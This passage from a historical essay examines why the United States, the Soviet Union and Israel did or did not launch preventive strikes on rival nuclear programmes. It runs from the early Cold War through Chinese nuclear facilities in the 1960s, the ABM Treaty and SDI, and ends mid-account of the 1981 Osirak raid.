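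NSC-68 recommended a race instead, with a rapid build-up of atomic and conventional forces. It also recommended that the United States be ready to strike pre-emptively. The Korean War began in June 1950, and American military spending more than tripled by 1953.

Two officials publicly argued for preventive war in the summer of 1950. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and on 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was the "weapon of dictators". He kept Matthews in his post until the following summer, then sent him to Ireland as ambassador. A week after Matthews spoke, a newspaper in Alabama printed an interview with Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College. "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb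 nests in a week," he said, if he got the order. The air force suspended him, and he retired at the end of the year.

### Eisenhower's decision

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb that August. In September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". This is the same motive as in Powell's argument about the cost of arming.

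In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against American principles. Eisenhower repeatedly asked what would come after such a war. In June he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, with no government and its people starving. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. His government's statement of basic national security policy, drafted that December, rejected both preventive war and any act intended to provoke one.

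### Conscience or weakness?

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) argues that senior officials took preventive war seriously, though historians had long treated it as a fringe idea, and that the fear of losing the atomic lead affected American policy from 1949 to 1954. In his account, the military build-up after NSC-68 was partly an attempt to regain enough strength to act more boldly. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) also traces the idea of preventive war through the Truman and Eisenhower administrations. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw heavily on *War for Peace*, list moral objections, war-weariness, faith in containment and the weakness of American forces among the reasons the United States did not wage such a war.

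Military weakness is enough to explain why the United States did not attack during its monopoly. With 13 bombs, or even 50, and few known targets, even a government without scruples would have had good reason to wait. By 1951 the United States had more than 400 bombs and the Soviet Union about 25, and few Soviet aircraft could reach American cities. But western Europe was still exposed, and the British, whose airfields the American bombers needed, did not want to take part in a preventive war. In December 1950 a remark by Truman about using the bomb in Korea alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and brought him to Washington. By 1954 the American arsenal was large enough to devastate the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union could destroy American cities too.

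The effect of the moral objection is harder to measure because the Soviet ability to retaliate grew along with American strength. Ridgway and Truman objected to starting a war, not to killing civilians. The same officers planned to bomb 70 cities if the Red Army invaded western Europe, and NSC-68 accepted striking first if an attack was imminent. The rule against starting a war ended Anderson's career and kept officers from arguing openly for one. But Eisenhower was willing to consider breaking the rule in 1953, and American officials later studied an attack on China's nuclear plants when China could not have hit back at American cities.

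## The United States, the Soviet Union and the Chinese bomb, 1960 to 1969

American generals who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s had few bombs and few known targets. China looked easier to attack in the early 1960s, because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had none and could not strike an American city. Two American presidents still chose not to attack the Chinese programme. In 1969, Soviet officials threatened to destroy China's small arsenal, but they also held back.

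### Kennedy's alarm

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. He thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. The Soviet Union helped at first and promised a sample bomb, but cooperation began to break down in June 1959 and the Soviets never delivered the bomb.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the American response from declassified papers. One of President John Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the Chinese programme and Cuba were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Later that month Kennedy told his advisers that the main purpose of the test-ban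 talks with Moscow was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb.

Officials feared the political effects at least as much as the military ones. A State Department report in 1961 warned that a Chinese test could make communism look like the future to many Asians and push neighbouring governments towards Beijing. CIA analysts expected other countries to want bombs of their own. One State Department official proposed helping India test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, calling the idea "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

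In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by Taiwan's army, air attacks and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who had once favoured force against the Soviet programme, wrote in a covering note that overt force was "unrealistic". China might sign the ban under pressure and then break it, and an American attack could lead to retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought the odds of success would be much better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

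### Harriman in Moscow

The Soviet Union was still formally allied with China under a 1950 treaty, but the two governments were quarrelling openly. A Pentagon official drew up a sequence of joint measures that would begin with Soviet persuasion and end with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese nuclear plants. At a White House meeting on 21 June 1963, someone raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on the plants, according to a diary entry in the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

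In July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to finish the test-ban treaty. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that the bomb would make its leaders "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off talks in Moscow, and other communist governments would have been appalled to learn that he was discussing an attack on China with the Americans.

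Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind, since his instructions referred only to "action". Bundy later described the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning". Yet the planning continued after Khrushchev refused. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished the plan in December. It required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

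In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and offered commandos if the Americans would supply transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as far away as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed 1961 landing in Cuba. The CIA and Taiwan still set up a group to study the raids.

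Baotou may have been the wrong target. The plant there made a uranium compound, and the explosive material for China's first bomb came from a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had believed that the bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had, and that Baotou housed the reactor that would make it. In 1963 American officials thought the Lanzhou building had room for less than half the equipment it needed, but by January 1964 the plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium. A commando raid that destroyed Baotou after that might not have delayed the test at all.

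### Robert Johnson's two studies

Kennedy had called the Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone in his government had carefully studied what it would change. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, did so in *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963) and concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could hit China, but China could not hit the United States, so Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless their own territory was under serious attack. Johnson wrote that even long-range missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry" (quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017).

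Johnson took the political danger more seriously. He expected Chinese leaders to hope their neighbours would lose confidence in American protection, and he thought they might take more risks in small military probes. He therefore argued that the United States should reassure its allies and keep enough conventional forces in the region to respond without nuclear weapons. It was already doing most of this, so he saw no need for a new policy.

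George Rathjens of the government's arms control agency made the best objection to Johnson's view late in 1964, in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. He argued that the United States would suffer far more than China if each lost two or three of its largest cities, so a small Chinese force might deter American leaders more than Johnson thought. But China was still years from having such a force.

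In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on whether to attack. Walt Rostow, his superior, sent *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* to Bundy as the "broad consensus" of the agencies involved. Johnson considered four methods:

- American bombers could hit the plants, but only with a large number of flights.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and the United States could not hide its help.
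- Agents inside China could attack on the ground, but the United States had none in a position to do it.
- About 100 commandos from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely.

A successful attack would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build bombs. But the Americans might not have found every site, and Johnson thought an attack would delay China by only four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would condemn the United States. Johnson preferred to keep a covert attack in reserve in case China attacked another country.

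### The decision of September 1964

After Kennedy's death in November 1963, Bundy stayed on as President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. He wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about action against the Chinese plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* treats the note as support for bombing, but Burr and Richelson think it could also have meant support for further study.

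On 15 September 1964 Bundy, Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone agreed that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action. If war with China broke out for some other reason, they would reconsider attacking its nuclear plants. They also wanted to ask Moscow once more about a joint warning or even a joint strike. President Johnson approved all this the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that a Chinese bomb would not matter against either superpower.

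The president was running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think both considerations mattered, along with Robert Johnson's calmer view of the bomb. The records show that officials were more concerned with risk and reputation than with conscience, but their use of the word "unprovoked" suggests that the objection to starting a war still influenced them somewhat.

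In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and CIA analysts concluded that the test site could be ready within two months. But they did not expect a test before 1965, because they believed China was still waiting for plutonium from Baotou. On 29 September the State Department told reporters that a test might come soon, hoping to make it less of a shock. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American scientists examined the fallout and were surprised to find that the bomb had used uranium instead of plutonium.

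### The Soviet threat of 1969

Soviet leaders were more worried about a nuclear China five years later. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, puts the Soviet dead at about 50 and thinks the Chinese were responding to earlier provocations. The two armies fought there again on 15 March. The Soviet government wanted talks, but China demanded that it first recognise the nineteenth-century border agreements as "unequal treaties". Another bloody clash followed in August on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

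On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked the State Department's William Stearman how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. The department asked its embassies to report any similar questions. A Soviet general in Tehran told the Americans that his country "would not hesitate" to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces. Moscow also sent the pro-Chinese Australian Communist Party a message so ominous that the party warned others of war.

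The United States responded by staying out of the quarrel. William Hyland, one of the White House's Soviet specialists, thought a limited war might solve the Chinese nuclear problem, but academic advisers to the State Department warned against any "whiff of collusion" with Moscow. Elliot Richardson, the department's second-ranking official, made the same point in a public speech in early September. At the end of the month Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, proposed that American diplomats deplore the reports of a Soviet attack plan. By then the danger was fading, and it isn't clear that the instruction ever went out.

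### Bluff and coercion

The State Department told Nixon that Davydov's question was a "curiosity" and that the chance of a Soviet attack on China was less than fifty-fifty. Kissinger wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike. It also says Nixon may have ordered the secret alert of American nuclear forces in October 1969 to deter one.

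Moscow's behaviour looks more like an attempt to frighten China than preparation for a surprise attack. A government about to strike would have had little reason to tell so many foreigners, any of whom might have warned Beijing. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. But there were troops on the border, and another clash might have led Soviet leaders to carry out a threat they had meant only to frighten China. They may also have wanted to keep the option of attacking open while they waited for an American answer.

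Chinese leaders took the threat seriously. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), they put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so, and left Beijing by October. In September, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin met Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport. Border talks began in October, after China dropped its demand about the unequal treaties. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

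Some of this might have happened anyway. By early August, before Davydov asked his question, a Pakistani envoy had told Kissinger that Zhou was ready to make some concessions on the border. But Zhou was already worried about a Soviet attack, so the concessions may have been a response to earlier Soviet pressure. And Moscow seems to have proposed the airport meeting, as Kissinger noted in *Kosygin's Mission to Peking*.

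*Standoffs*, a study of nuclear crises, argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion. The Soviet threat of 1969 probably did help to bring China into talks, which is more than that view predicts, but it achieved little else. China kept its bombs, and the two countries did not settle their border for more than a decade. China also began secret contacts with the United States, the other main Soviet rival, partly out of fear of the Soviet Union.

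### Why neither attacked

Each power wanted the other's consent to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Soviet approval would have reduced the risk that Moscow would defend its ally, and American approval would have removed the Soviet fear that Washington would exploit a long war in Asia. Neither got the other's consent, partly because each benefited from the other's trouble with China.

Both also feared what would follow the first attack. Zhou warned through the Pakistani envoy that China would answer a Soviet strike with a war that would "know no boundaries". By then an attacker also had to consider nuclear retaliation. According to the American intelligence estimate *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program*, China could already strike targets in its region.

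Incomplete intelligence was mainly an American problem. Soviet engineers had helped to plan some of the Chinese plants, so Moscow probably knew more about them. American analysts thought Soviet leaders would hesitate to bomb the plants because doing so could not permanently remove the Chinese threat.

American officials began by calling a Chinese bomb intolerable and came to think they could live with it, while Soviet officials grew more alarmed. Khrushchev and Dobrynin had dismissed the danger, and Dobrynin was still calm four days after the test, according to a State Department record of his talk with Rusk. By 1969 Soviet officials were asking about a strike. The border fighting explains much of the Soviet change, since even a small arsenal is more alarming when it belongs to a neighbour who has just killed your soldiers.

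### Predictions and results

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Kennedy and Bundy: a nuclear China would upset world politics and endanger the American position in Asia | China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not begin a general campaign against its neighbours |
| State Department, 1961: Asian governments would drift towards Beijing | Most reacted calmly, though China's prestige rose and support for keeping it out of the United Nations weakened |
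| CIA, 1961: other countries would want the bomb | Indian and Japanese leaders considered it; India tested a device in 1974 and Japan never has |
| US Navy, 1965: Chinese submarines could strike American territory within a few years | China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s |
| Robert Johnson, 1963: China would avoid major risks but might probe more boldly | China fired on a Soviet patrol in 1969, then negotiated |

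Burr and Richelson conclude that Robert Johnson and the CIA analysts who expected a cautious China were much closer to the truth than Kennedy. The fighting on Zhenbao is some evidence against that conclusion, because China attacked the troops of a far stronger nuclear power less than five years after its first test, though the attack fits Johnson's warning about probes. The most accurate of the gloomy predictions was that nuclear weapons would spread, and a successful strike on China's nuclear programme might have delayed the Indian bomb. But it could also have ruled out the American opening to China, which Nixon came to favour partly because China had nuclear weapons. He met Mao in Beijing in February 1972.

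## The Soviet Union and American missile defence, 1967 to 1987

Three months after meeting Mao, Nixon went to Moscow and signed a treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles. By then the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons. Each worried that the other would learn to shoot down missiles in flight and might then no longer fear retaliation. Soviet leaders had dismissed this danger in 1967, but it became one of their main concerns after President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to build a missile shield.

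### How a shield can threaten

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and A also has 200 interceptors. Each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying the warhead it is fired at.

If B attacks first with all 1,000 of its warheads, A can fire one interceptor at each of 200 of them and will destroy about 140. The other 860 or so get through, so the shield is almost useless.

If A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 100 left to fire back. A can now fire two interceptors at each one. Each interceptor has a 30 percent chance of missing, so the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and about nine warheads get through.

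Even after a very successful first strike, A would have faced 100 warheads without the shield, compared with nine nuclear explosions with it. Nine would still be a catastrophe, and A's leaders would probably hold back. But B cannot count on that, and has to expect A to take more risks in a crisis. B might even fire first, for fear of losing its missiles on the ground.

B can also respond cheaply by adding decoys. If it sends 300 decoys that A cannot tell from real warheads along with its 100 surviving warheads, A faces 400 targets and can fire at only half of them. About 65 real warheads get through.

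The example assumes that A can destroy nine-tenths of B's warheads in one attack. That is very hard to do against missiles on submarines, but the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, many of them in fixed silos.

### The bargain of 1972

In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up building large missile defences. He estimated that one would cost $15 to 20 billion or more. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow and wasn't interested. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021), who later led the Soviet delegation at the arms talks, sums up the Soviet view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

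Kosygin was still defending that view in 1967. According to a British record in the National Security Archive (1967), he accepted that one side's defences would push the other to build more offensive weapons, but he thought nuclear war would be impossible if every country perfected its defences. In another record in the same archive, he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

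In June 1967 Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, which Read wrote for the State Department, summarises their talks. Johnson wanted a time and place for negotiations on missile defence. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones. He said he might agree to talks that covered both kinds. The Americans said they had this in mind, but he answered that the war in Vietnam and the conflict in the Middle East had to come first, and he left without naming a date.

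McNamara's point about cost was the strongest argument for a treaty. If a warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the attacker can always outbuild the defender, and both sides spend more without becoming safer. Soviet planners seem to have learned this from their own system. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans, probably because an attacker could overwhelm Moscow's defences or exhaust their interceptors. Soviet leaders also wanted to stop the American system, Safeguard, which Nixon planned to build at 12 sites.

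*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes a memorandum that Kissinger wrote to Nixon in May 1969. Kissinger thought a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing heavier retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis. Soviet leaders later accused the Americans of wanting missile defences for this reason, so their fear had some basis.

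Opposition in Congress ruled out Kissinger's preference. Many members distrusted the technology and feared an arms race, and in August 1969 Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie in the Senate to keep Safeguard's funding. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress, but the Soviet delegates liked the idea.

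The two sides still disagreed about offensive weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. In May 1971 they settled on a permanent treaty for defences and a temporary agreement on some offensive missiles. Nixon also wanted a deal before the 1972 election. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both documents on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), had these main terms:

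- Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory.
- Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers.
- New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards.
- Either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

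In 1974 the two governments cut the number of areas each could defend to one. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon shut down.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) explains that each side checked the other's compliance by means such as satellite reconnaissance. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. Launchers and radars, like the battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty, were large and slow to build, so the Soviet Union could accept these checks without admitting foreign inspectors, whom Stalin had refused in 1946.

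Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. Scholars have long seen this kind of reasoning as the basis of American and Soviet arms control, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions that view. Kissinger's 1969 memorandum also gives reason to doubt it. He defended the treaty only after Congress had ruled out the alternative.

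### Reagan's programme

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a research programme on how to intercept missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", and its most ambitious ideas involved lasers and other weapons in space. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied in the newspaper *Pravda*. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reported his charge that the United States wanted to be able to strike first while leaving the Soviet Union unable to strike back. The two governments had changed places since 1967, when Kosygin defended missile defences against American objections.

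The announcement came as the United States was modernising its nuclear forces and preparing to put missiles in Europe that could, in theory, hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Soviet officials saw the announcement and these measures as a coordinated attempt to overturn the nuclear balance.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior official who dealt with the defence industry and arms control. At first the Soviet Union did little beyond diplomacy and propaganda. In August 1983 it proposed a ban on weapons in space and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons, but it had been seeking such a ban before Reagan's speech. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Velikhov and his colleagues also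 worked with American scientists on public reports about SDI.

Despite the commission's doubts, the Soviet defence industry asked for a programme of its own. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research efforts, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons. They were meant to give the country the technology for a layered missile defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and designers had used the American programme to win money for them.

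### One word at Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but his military advisers would not accept them without limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes four of the papers that officials wrote before Gorbachev met Reagan in Iceland in October 1986. One described SDI as an attempt to make a first strike possible "without the fear of retaliation".

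The same paper estimated that the United States could not fully deploy defences in space until after 2010. Even then, about 1 percent of Soviet warheads would get through. The two sides were discussing a limit of 7,500 warheads each, so about 75 would get through if the Soviet Union fired first. If an American attack had already destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet warheads, only seven or eight would get through.

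The officials wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years. This would give Soviet engineers time to do similar research, in which they were four or five years behind, and to develop countermeasures. The promise also had to cover testing, because the United States could not have deployed a full system within ten years and a ban on deployment alone would have constrained it very little.

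At the last session, on 12 October, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and abolish the rest in another five. The US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) records Reagan saying that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him, and Gorbachev replying that they could do it. But Gorbachev insisted that the Americans test SDI's space weapons only in laboratories for those ten years. Reagan, who had promised voters he would not give up SDI, asked Gorbachev to drop the word "laboratories" as a personal favour. Gorbachev said people at home would call him a "dummy" if he did. The meeting ended without an agreement.

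Reagan couldn't see why anyone would object to a defence against missiles that no longer existed, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev was thinking about the ten years it would take to eliminate them, when the Soviet Union would be destroying its missiles while the United States tested weapons that could shoot down the remaining ones. If the Americans abandoned the deal halfway, they would be much closer to a working shield and have fewer missiles to stop. Reagan could not bind his successors to share the technology or finish disarming. Baruch's plan had run into the same kind of commitment problem 40 years earlier.

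### Cheaper answers

Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, asked the armed forces and industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American missile defence system. They presented their plans in July 1987.

One set of Soviet plans was for missiles that were harder to stop, with engines that burned for a shorter time, heat-absorbing coatings, decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. The designers also studied giving the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, eight separate second stages, so that the defence would have many more targets soon after launch. The simplest answer would have been to keep more warheads, but that would have meant giving up the cuts Gorbachev wanted.

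The Soviet Union also had plans for attacking the satellites on which the shield would depend. Soviet officials expected these plans to cost about 5 percent as much as their programme for ground-based defences, and less than 1 percent as much as their programme for space-based ones.

| Soviet programme | Approved | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defences | Moscow's new system began trial service in 1989; other work slowed |
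| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons | Work on beam weapons apparently stopped in 1987 |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | August 1987 | Missiles able to get past a shield | Kept as a contingency plan |
| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Attacks on satellites from the ground and air | One weapon in service from 1991 to 1993 |

As the cheaper plans advanced, the attempt to match SDI lost support. Its most prominent project was a laser spacecraft called Skif. The version ready for launch in 1987 was little more than a mock-up, but testing weapons parts in space would have embarrassed Gorbachev, who was asking Reagan to give up such tests. Officials cancelled most of Skif's experiments in February, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May, but a software error kept Skif from reaching orbit. Work on its successor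 had stopped by September.

Gorbachev also changed his negotiating position. In February 1987 he told the Politburo that the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested negotiating separately on medium-range missiles, which until then had been part of a package with long-range weapons and SDI. Gorbachev announced the change two days later, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing those missiles.

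Podvig thinks the Soviet Union in effect dropped the issue of SDI at that summit, largely because its leaders now trusted their countermeasures. But in Nazarkin's account, the summit's joint statement on missile defence was so vague that each side interpreted it differently, and the dispute kept blocking a treaty on long-range weapons until September 1989. That month, the Soviet Union stopped demanding a binding pledge to stay in the ABM Treaty and said instead that it would leave the new treaty if the Americans broke the old one. Nazarkin had suggested this change in 1986, so he may overstate how much it mattered. But the dates support him, and the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991.

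### Was an attack ever considered?

Soviet planners prepared to use force against SDI, but only against satellites in orbit. One system, Naryad-V, would have launched interceptors on existing long-range missiles, and officials discussed deploying a hundred. Engineers flew it once, in November 1990, without a target. When the Soviet foreign ministry tried to cancel another anti-satellite weapon, the weapon's makers argued that the country would need it to destroy American satellites or to use in negotiations.

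Podvig mentions no proposal to attack the United States or its laboratories before the shield was ready, and the papers that Holloway published contain none. Such a proposal could still have existed, because Kataev worked on weapons and arms control and might not have seen secret war plans. But a preventive strike would have made little sense. Soviet experts thought the shield was decades away and might never work well. The research was spread across the United States, which could answer any attack with thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union could also defeat the shield later at a small fraction of its cost.

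### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Some American writers believe that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) confronted the Soviet Union with an arms race it could not afford, which forced it to make concessions and eventually caused its collapse. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports a weaker claim by Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, that SDI played some role in the end of the Cold War and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

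The best evidence for such a role comes from Gorbachev, who told the Politburo before Reykjavik that a new stage of the arms race would be "beyond our strength" because the country was already at the limit of what it could do. Fear of the future cost was therefore one of his reasons for seeking a deal.

But the Soviet Union never paid that cost. Podvig found that the most expensive projects, such as the Moscow defences and the Energiya rocket that launched Skif, were older than SDI, and that most of the others existed only on paper. He has no reliable figures for Soviet military spending, so he relies on what engineers built and tested. From that evidence, he thinks the response to SDI is unlikely to have put any measurable strain on the economy. Soviet officials rarely debated moving military money to civilian uses until about 1988, after they had made their main decisions about SDI.

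Nazarkin believed the Americans were trying to tempt Moscow into a ruinous race. In September 1989 the Americans invited Soviet scientists to tour two SDI laboratories, and eight went that December. Nazarkin accompanied them to repeat the official position, which he says he did "in a robotic fashion". The scientists were fascinated, but Soviet policy did not change.

SDI also delayed some of the agreements it supposedly brought about. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts at Reykjavik but went home without them because of SDI. Podvig adds that the programme strengthened Soviet officials who wanted to continue the arms race and gave missile designers a reason to improve their weapons.

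### After the treaty

President George H. W. Bush reduced SDI in 1991 to a defence against small attacks. Ten years later his son, President George W. Bush, worried about future missiles from North Korea and Iraq and decided that even a limited national defence would violate the ABM Treaty. He gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later. Russia had reserved the right to leave START in response but did not do so.

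On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included Avangard, a warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres to evade defences. Soviet designers had won approval for a gliding warhead in February 1987, while looking for ways to defeat SDI, and had flown one twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004, this time presenting it as a response to George W. Bush's missile defences.

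## Attacks on Iraq and Syria, 1981 to 2007

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme but held back, partly because they feared retaliation from the rival or its allies. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country retaliated. Iraq then built a larger programme in secret, while Syria apparently gave up.

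### A reactor from France

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium, and a smaller one for training. The pair became known as Osirak. By signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

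Other countries had good reason to doubt that promise. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes Israel's response in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israeli diplomats asked France to cancel the reactor sale. When that failed, Israel leaked alarming stories to the press. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor cores awaiting shipment in France. Three scientists and engineers working for Iraq were then murdered, probably by Israeli agents. France delivered the reactor anyway.

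Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within days Iranian aircraft bombed Tuwaitha, the nuclear complex near Baghdad that housed the Osirak reactor. They did little harm to the reactor. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

### The raid of 7 June 1981

On 14 October 1980, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked his security cabinet to approve an attack. The head of military intelligence and the deputy prime minister both doubted that Iraq could build a bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, other opponents feared that even a successful raid would only postpone the problem and would turn world opinion against Israel. Begin, who had lost his parents and brother in the Holocaust, told the ministers that there would not be another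 one, and none of them openly opposed him.

Begin also faced a deadline. Bombing the reactor once it was running might spread radioactive material, so he wanted to attack before it started.

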